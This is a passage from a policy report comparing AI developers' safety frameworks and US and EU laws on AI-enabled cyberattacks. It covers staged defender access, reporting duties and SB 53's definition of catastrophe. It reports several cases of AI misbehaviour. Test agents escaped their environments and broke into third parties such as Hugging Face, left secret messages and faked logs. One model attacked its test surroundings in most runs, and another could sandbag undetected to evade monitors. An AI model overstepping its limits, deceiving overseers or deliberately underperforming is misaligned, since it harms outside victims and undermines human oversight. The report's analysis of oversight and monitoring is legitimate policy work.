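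The rating also tested OpenAI's promise to halt development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 revision, had already objected that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. It released the model less than four weeks later.

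OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new requirements, which included stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of everything Astra did with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

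OpenAI wrote these requirements while it was already developing the first model that needed them, and it also judged whether they were good enough. It can still argue that they were the missing standards.

### Minor misuse and accidents during testing

All four American companies leave less severe misuse to rules outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic points to its usage policy, and the other three point to their wider safety practices. Asking a chatbot for a few phishing emails will not push a model over a threshold, but the user may lose their account, as happened with the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic classifies cyber requests to its public model Fable 5 as prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use or benign, and blocks, monitors or allows them accordingly.

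This division of labour is reasonable because a usage policy can deal with a single request, while a threshold applies to a whole model. But a company can enforce a usage policy only where it can see the requests, so the policy does little to stop misuse of open-weight models.

| Framework | Individual and criminal group | State | Catastrophic | Unintended AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered if AI greatly increases the scale of attacks | Not treated separately | Covered | Partly in the 2025 framework; directly in rules added since August 2026 |
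| Google DeepMind | Only where harm would be severe | Only where harm would be severe; weaker protection against theft by states | Covered | Partly, under misalignment, with an exemption for further development |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Left to the usage policy | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold; separate compliance framework | Only sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe |
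| Meta | Covered if losses are large, including from scams | Included in threat scenarios | Covered | Only if Meta loses the ability to test or monitor a model |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Depends on the threat source assessed | Depends on the threat source assessed | Red line for intolerable risk | Tests of deception and self-replication come closest |

These frameworks poorly cover attacks by a developer's own model during testing. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. Its safeguards for models that reach a separate threshold, for those that might undermine human control, also cover high-risk use inside the company but not "further development", which seems to include many tests. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A model that deletes a stranger's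 records during a test does not meet it, although Anthropic also promises regular reports on how its models behave and how it monitors them.

In August 2026, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a hacking test and broke into another organisation's systems, as US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) recounted in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta was the third major developer to report such behaviour, after OpenAI and Anthropic (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026).

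Meta's framework has a section on loss of control that also applies to internal use. It focuses on Meta losing the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in operation. A model can attack a third party without causing either loss. Blunt Rochester asked how Meta contains its models and who authorises weaker guardrails during a test, and those questions are more useful here than which threshold the model had crossed.

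OpenAI came closest to covering such attacks beforehand. Its framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by a model rated High, but only for large-scale internal use, and before July its monitoring did not cover some training and test runs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were operating in one of these monitoring gaps. OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by a model, from development onward, as a route to severe harm alongside misuse.

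In November OpenAI published further rules, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Under these rules, training takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a research model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI also adapted the hardest ExploitGym exercises to check whether a model would attack the systems around the test instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement, unless Astra held back because it recognised the check.

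### Access for defenders first

If a developer holds a strong model back, defenders can't use it either. Developers have responded with staged access, which gives trusted defenders a model earlier than the public or with fewer restrictions.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, is a programme of this kind. Its partners were meant to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic restricted the model even though its policy has no cyber threshold. A company can act cautiously without a threshold, but outsiders then have no written rule to hold it to next time.

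The head start helps only to the extent that it produces patches, and VulnCheck's count suggests it has produced few so far.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has more than one level of access. Astra's most advanced hacking abilities were to go first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue customers. GPT-6 Cyber went to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as a tool for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

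The model's results explain why defenders want it and why OpenAI restricts it. Bot Mutiny reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. The model also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as serious and began to fix.

Vetting establishes who a customer is, but that only roughly predicts how the account will be used. An employee may misuse it, or a criminal may steal the password. Attackers already buy resold access to ordinary accounts, and an account with fewer filters would be worth more to them.

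Critics complain that filters on AI models hinder the people they are supposed to help. Their best example is from July, when Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model to study its own break-in because filters on commercial models restricted its investigation. The agents that attacked the company ran without filters. An investigator has to show a model real attack commands and ask what they do, and a filter may barely distinguish that from a request by the attacker.

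OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks not obviously related to security. Its main response is vetted access. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published in October, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can gain an advantage from AI before strong attacking abilities become widely available.

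Vetted access suits a security company that applies in advance, but it is less help to a hospital that has never heard of Daybreak and discovers an intruder on a Saturday night. Developers could approve likely victims beforehand, or let them use a filtered model to read logs and explain suspicious code, tasks that are much less useful to an attacker than writing exploits. Until they do, an open-weight model that the victim already has running may be more practical, even if it is weaker.

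### Whether a threshold of ability measures risk

A capability threshold leaves out most of the factors that determine how much harm a model could cause. A test of hacking ability mainly helps estimate one of the four numbers in SaferAI's loss formula, the chance of success. Suppose two models have identical scores, but one company gives its model to 50 vetted firms and the other publishes its model's parameters. The second model could cause far more harm, but both would fall on the same side of any threshold based on those scores.

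How much a model's ability helps attackers also depends on timing. IT Brief New Zealand describes a draft scale that Anthropic and its Glasswing partners developed for rating jailbreaks. Their example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A model that identified it before the public knew would have given attackers a great advantage, but the same ability gives them nothing today because ordinary scanners can identify the flaw too.

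Developers still have good reason to measure a model's abilities, because they can do so before release. They can't count the criminals who will use the model next year, and by the time damage appears in incident figures, it is too late to prevent. Abilities are also difficult to take back once the model's parameters are public. Like a blood alcohol limit for drivers, an ability threshold gives a clear point at which to act, even though it doesn't predict particular harms.

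Meta's approach starts from the harmful outcomes it wants to prevent, which Meta argues change less than models' abilities do. These outcomes help Meta choose the right tests, but it still has to test what a model can do to find out whether the model could contribute to one of them.

The objection applies less to the frameworks as a whole than to the thresholds alone. When a model crosses a threshold, Google DeepMind and OpenAI make a second assessment of how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind also considers how many people will have access and how often misuse has happened before. These assessments address risk, but they depend much more on the company's own judgement than the thresholds do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomes several changes but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement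 with limited outside accountability.

In the second assessment, Google DeepMind may take into account that another company already offers a similar model with fewer safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it could weaken protection across the industry because small increases compound. If five companies in turn each release a model that makes attackers 10% more effective than the one before, attackers end up 61% more effective.

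Anthropic has a partial check on arguments about added risk. If such an argument plays a major part in its decision to go ahead, its board and an independent trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms. Its policy has no cyber threshold, so it is unclear whether a decision about hacking ability would ever reach the board and the trust.

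Both kinds of assessment also depend on models trying their best on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI had not found it doing so without being told to. Under its framework, the company should respond to this risk by assuming the highest ability the model might plausibly have. That ability becomes harder to estimate as models get better at hiding it.

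## Which attacks laws and government policy cover

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Laws add penalties and reporting duties, but legislators wrote most of them with a human attacker in mind. Computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally break into computer systems. Other rules require organisations that run important services, and companies that make software, to protect their systems and report attacks. Newer rules apply to companies that develop AI models.

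### Crimes that require intent

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. Other parts cover damage to computers and extortion. The Act does not mention AI, but a criminal who has an AI agent break into a company commits the same offence as one who types the commands.

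The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorised access, but only sometimes intent to cause harm. Robert Morris, who released the Morris worm, argued that he had not meant to damage anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to get into computers he had no right to use. The current Act punishes deliberate damage most severely, but it also covers reckless and accidental damage that results from deliberate unauthorised access.

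The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, commits about eighty countries, including the United States and Britain, to similar laws. They must criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". They must also criminalise making or selling programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such offences, if the maker or seller intends that use. This second requirement would cover the British ransomware seller whom Anthropic banned, even if no buyer ever used the product. An ordinary coding agent would fall outside it because the agent's main purpose is lawful.

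The treaty also makes companies liable for offences, but only those committed by people, not by AI agents. Either a senior person must commit the offence for the company's benefit, or poor supervision must allow somebody under the company's authority to do so.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, uses nearly the same definition of illegal access, including the word "intentionally". More than seventy countries signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia and China, which never joined the Budapest Convention. The United States did not sign then. The treaty takes effect only after forty countries ratify it. It mainly helps police in different countries share evidence, which matters more for catching ransom gangs than a new definition would.

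Computer-crime law has little practical effect on state attackers. A foreign intelligence officer who hacks an American company commits a crime under American law, and American prosecutors have charged such officers, but their own governments are unlikely to hand them over. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence agencies.

### Duties on operators and software makers

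Reporting rules depend less on the attacker's motive. The EU's NIS2 directive applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. It requires them to manage their security risks and to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, then a fuller report within 72 hours. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others.

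Under NIS2, an organisation must state in its early warning whether it suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". An attack that nobody intended is therefore still reportable, and the victim doesn't have to know who or what was responsible. NIS2 fits unintended AI attacks better than any hacking law, although it places the duty to report on the victim.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. It set 11 September 2026 as the date they must start reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, and 11 December 2027 as the date most of its other requirements take effect, including secure design and patching. These rules help defend against every kind of attacker, but the reporting duty has a gap. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. If an AI agent finds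 a zero-day during a test and uses it against a system outside the test, the software's maker could argue that there was no malicious actor. The maker might still have to report the event if it also counted as a severe incident affecting the product's security.

Congress passed the American equivalent for infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but its detailed rules are still not final. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes a further round of public meetings in June. The final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once it takes effect, covered organisations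 will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports. Mascellino notes that its questions about an intruder's activity now use ATT&CK terms, which should make reports easier to compare. But ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that chains an attack together, so the reports may not show how many attacks AI agents ran.

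### The EU's code for AI developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025. The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence.

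The code describes cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". This includes making attacks much easier for malicious people and making them much more damaging. Both involve AI helping attackers, so an attack can count even if a person directs every step. The code sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses from cyber offence. Developers must decide what level of risk is acceptable and justify it to the EU's AI Office.

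Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, an exemption that is important for unintended attacks. Under the code, signatories should manage risk throughout a model's life, but it is uncertain how far the Commission could enforce that for a model that never reaches the market.

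### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Nearly all of them depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so its wording decides which cyberattacks the law covers. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model must materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

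- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is evading the control of its developer or user. The third is carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

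The definition's section on weapons covers cases where a model helps a human, but its section on cyberattacks does not. If a model helps a terrorist build a biological weapon that kills sixty people, the event is within the definition. If the model instead helps the terrorist shut down a hospital network and sixty people die, the event is outside the definition as long as the terrorist stays in charge.

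The hard cases are between those extremes. Suppose each attack below causes $2 billion in property losses.

| Hypothetical attack | Inside SB 53's definition? |
|---|---|
| A person has a model write a self-spreading program, then releases it | Probably not; the model does not carry out the attack |
| A person approves each main stage of an agent's attack | Probably not |
| A person gives an agent a goal and returns fifteen hours later | Arguably yes |
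| An agent leaves a test and attacks without anyone noticing | Yes |
| Agents commit 4,000 unconnected thefts of $500,000 | Probably not; there is no single incident |

The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, whose operators sometimes approved an agent's work after two minutes, resembles the second row. SB 53 does not define "meaningful" supervision, so a court could decide that a two-minute review was too little. If the court decided it was enough, the law would cover an unsupervised attack but not a supervised one that did the same damage.

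The definition could arguably be read more broadly. The legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with AI-enabled hacking as an example, and the law requires courts to interpret it liberally. But even a liberal reading has to give the words about human oversight some effect.

The money threshold can also be hard to apply. The damage from NotPetya would easily exceed it, but much of the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack was lost production, and it is unclear how much of a factory's lost output counts as "loss of property". SB 53 includes intangible property, such as data, and excludes any fall in the value of shares.

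SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It applied whether the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it, so it included attacks directed by humans. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now considers the narrower SB 53 a mistake. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, writes that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53.

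### What developers must do in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest of these companies. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

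Publishing these documents lets outsiders check whether a company has kept its word. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is only an allegation, but under California's law, breaking such a promise can be a legal violation.

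Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

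A foreign state could copy a company's best model without triggering this duty, as long as nobody got hurt. That is a strange result for a law about dangerous models, because a thief can run the copy without safeguards, and once the theft leads to an injury, it is too late for an early report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way, so New York's law has the same restriction on cyberattacks. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, shorter than California's, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that victims cannot sue under the Act. Illinois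 has also enacted a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

The reporting duties differ in who has to act and how soon.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | 24 hours | Applies through national laws |
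| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours | Reporting duty due from September 2026 |
| CIRCIA | Covered infrastructure organisations | Qualifying incident or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | Final rule pending in November |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In effect |
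| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### The White House accord

The main federal policy for AI developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

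The accord included no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

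None of these dated commitments specifies a kind of attack. How much they reduce cyber risk will depend on the standards the companies write for themselves in January. For example, an auditor could find the fault behind Anthropic's four incidents by checking whether test environments were really offline, but might miss it by checking only whether the company had a policy on this.

### A novice extorts a clinic

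A man in Ohio with no technical training might persuade a commercial chatbot to write ransomware. He might then lock the files of a California clinic with thirty staff, copy 2,000 patient records and demand $40,000.

He is plainly liable, even if a model wrote the code, because he intended the access, the damage and the threat, and each is an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Deliberate damage that impairs medical care can bring up to ten years in prison for a first offence, or up to life if he knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

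The model's developer almost certainly committed no crime, because it did not intend the attack. The clinic would struggle to sue the developer under the hacking law, which bars claims for negligent design of software. The clinic could sue for negligence under state law, but it would have to show that the model's safeguards were unreasonably weak and that the developer should be liable for another person's crime.

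The clinic must report the breach, and American health-privacy rules give it up to 60 days to notify the patients and the federal health department if 500 or more people are affected. CIRCIA adds no requirement yet, and the rule proposed in 2024 would probably have exempted a clinic this small. *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), published by Paubox, which sells secure email to clinics, still advises healthcare providers to plan for both the health-privacy and CIRCIA deadlines. In the EU, a clinic with thirty staff would usually be too small for NIS2 to cover, but data-protection law would normally give it 72 hours to report the stolen records.

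The developer does not have to report the attack under SB 53, because a person directed it and the harm is far below the thresholds. It might have to report the attack under the EU's code if a patient died and the model had contributed, even indirectly. If the developer bans the man's account, it can choose whether to tell anyone.

### A model breaks into a third party during a test

While a developer is testing an agent's hacking ability, the agent could leave the test environment and break into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

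On the usual reading of the hacking laws, nobody has committed a crime, because the engineers meant to run a test and did not intend to access the victim's computers. Morris's conviction doesn't help a prosecutor much, because Morris did mean his program to enter other people's machines. California's hacking law also requires the offender to act "knowingly". If staff saw the agent inside the victim's network and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that they had adopted the intrusion as their own. A company that repeated the test with the same open connection would also find it harder to claim that it didn't expect the intrusion.

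The developer is more exposed to a civil claim. The victim could argue that the developer was negligent to run a hacking agent without proper isolation or monitoring. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove carelessness and a loss that the courts will compensate, and many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A company that spent a month investigating and replacing passwords might therefore recover less than one whose servers were physically damaged.

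The law's biggest gap was in reporting. After the Hugging Face attack, LawAI, a legal research group, checked it against the four kinds of incident in SB 53 and found that three did not apply. Whether the fourth, deception against the developer, applies is less clear. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which seems to be deception. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so that exclusion may not apply. However, the deception must also have demonstrated a materially greater risk of fifty casualties or a billion dollars in losses, which is difficult to show.

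California decided that the attack did not have to be reported. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold".

The EU's code comes closer to covering the attack at Hugging Face. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, a category that includes cyberattacks, within five days. But most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so OpenAI could argue that the Act's exemption for testing applied to most of the attack.

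The victim may also have legal duties. If it is a large enough hosting company in the EU, NIS2 could require it to give a warning within 24 hours, and data-protection law would also apply if personal data were stolen. The victim would then have to report an attack it did not understand, while the only company able to explain the attack might not have to disclose anything.

### The rules against the five categories

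| Rule | Individual and criminal group | State | Catastrophic | Unintended AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Covered | Covered on paper; arrests are rare | Covered if a person intended the access | Not covered unless a person knowingly lets it continue |
| NIS2 and CIRCIA | Victim reports, if large enough and in a listed sector | The same | The same | Covered by NIS2; CIRCIA depends on the final rule |
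| Cyber Resilience Act | Maker reports exploited flaws | The same | The same | Doubtful, because of "malicious actor" |
| EU AI Act and code | Covered if AI enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks | The same | Covered, without a numerical threshold | Partly, with an exemption for testing before release |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Only if catastrophic and without meaningful human oversight | The same | Covered on those terms | Only with catastrophic risk, death or injury |
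| White House accord | No specific commitment | No specific commitment | No specific commitment | No specific commitment |

### Attacks that people direct

The case for adding human-directed cyberattacks to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is that people directed most of the AI-enabled attacks on record. Because the law leaves these attacks out, it will also produce little evidence about the most familiar route to a cyber catastrophe, since developers don't have to include it in the assessments they summarise for the state. California could fix this with a short amendment that treats expert-level help with a cyberattack as the law already treats expert-level help with a biological weapon, and keeps the thresholds of fifty people and $1 billion.

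Opponents can argue that criminal law already punishes the attacker, and that a developer should not be responsible for every misuse of a general-purpose tool. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to assess and disclose risks, and does not make them liable for what their customers do. The threat of prison also does little to deter a state's hackers. Opponents can also point out that code is harder to classify as harmful than instructions for a nerve agent, since defenders need similar help.

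Large developers already assess misuse by humans, but SB 53 may not hold them to everything they promise about hacking. The law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, though it requires a framework only for catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A company with more than one policy document, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, could therefore put its broader promises in a document that the state does not enforce. The EU's code has less of this problem because its definition starts with what the model enables.

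### Intrusions that nobody intended

Requiring reports of unintended intrusions has wider support. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called the attack a "warning shot" and asked companies for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

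Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four triggers for reporting would require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the draft. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason, to learn about faults before they cause a crash.

The best argument against a new reporting duty is that OpenAI disclosed its part without one. It did so one day after connecting its agents with the break-in, far sooner than the 15 days SB 53 allows. A broad duty could also overwhelm a small state office with reports of minor failures, such as an agent trying a wrong password. Both objections affect how a legislature should write the duty more than whether it should have one. The legislature could require a report only when an agent gets into somebody else's system, which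 would exclude failed attempts. OpenAI's disclosure in 2026, when the victim was already investigating, is weak evidence of what another company would do if nobody had noticed the break-in.

A reporting duty would still miss attacks that the developer doesn't notice. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its four incidents, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. A law would also have to require developers to monitor their tests, or at least to keep the records so that somebody could search them later.

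Criminal law probably needs less change. Making accidental intrusion a crime could deter developers from running the tests that reveal what their models can do. Negligence law can, at least in principle, compensate victims, and the risk of liability gives developers a reason to isolate their tests. A narrow offence of recklessly running an attacking agent on an open network would be easier to defend, because careful testing would remain legal. But it is hard to tell whether such an offence is necessary until courts have decided a few civil cases.

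### Small developers and unchecked claims

SB 53's size limits leave out many of the people who could make a model more dangerous. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards uses far too little computing power to count as a frontier developer. The legislature chose to accept this gap, noting in the law that smaller companies' models might need further legislation. Lower limits would be hard to enforce against anonymous or foreign developers, and would burden honest small companies first. Against attacks that use these models, security duties on operators and software makers are likely to do more good, because a patch works whatever model the attacker uses.

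Larger developers raise a different problem, because the state sees mainly what they choose to write down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law lacks verification, and quotes the state's expert report that "transparency alone is insufficient". The accord's auditors could provide some of that verification, but the companies will choose and presumably pay them, and can withdraw from the accord because it is voluntary. Supporters of the present law can answer that false statements about catastrophic risk are already punishable and that employees who report serious dangers have legal protection, but those provisions help less when a company mistakenly believes that its test network is offline, as Anthropic did.
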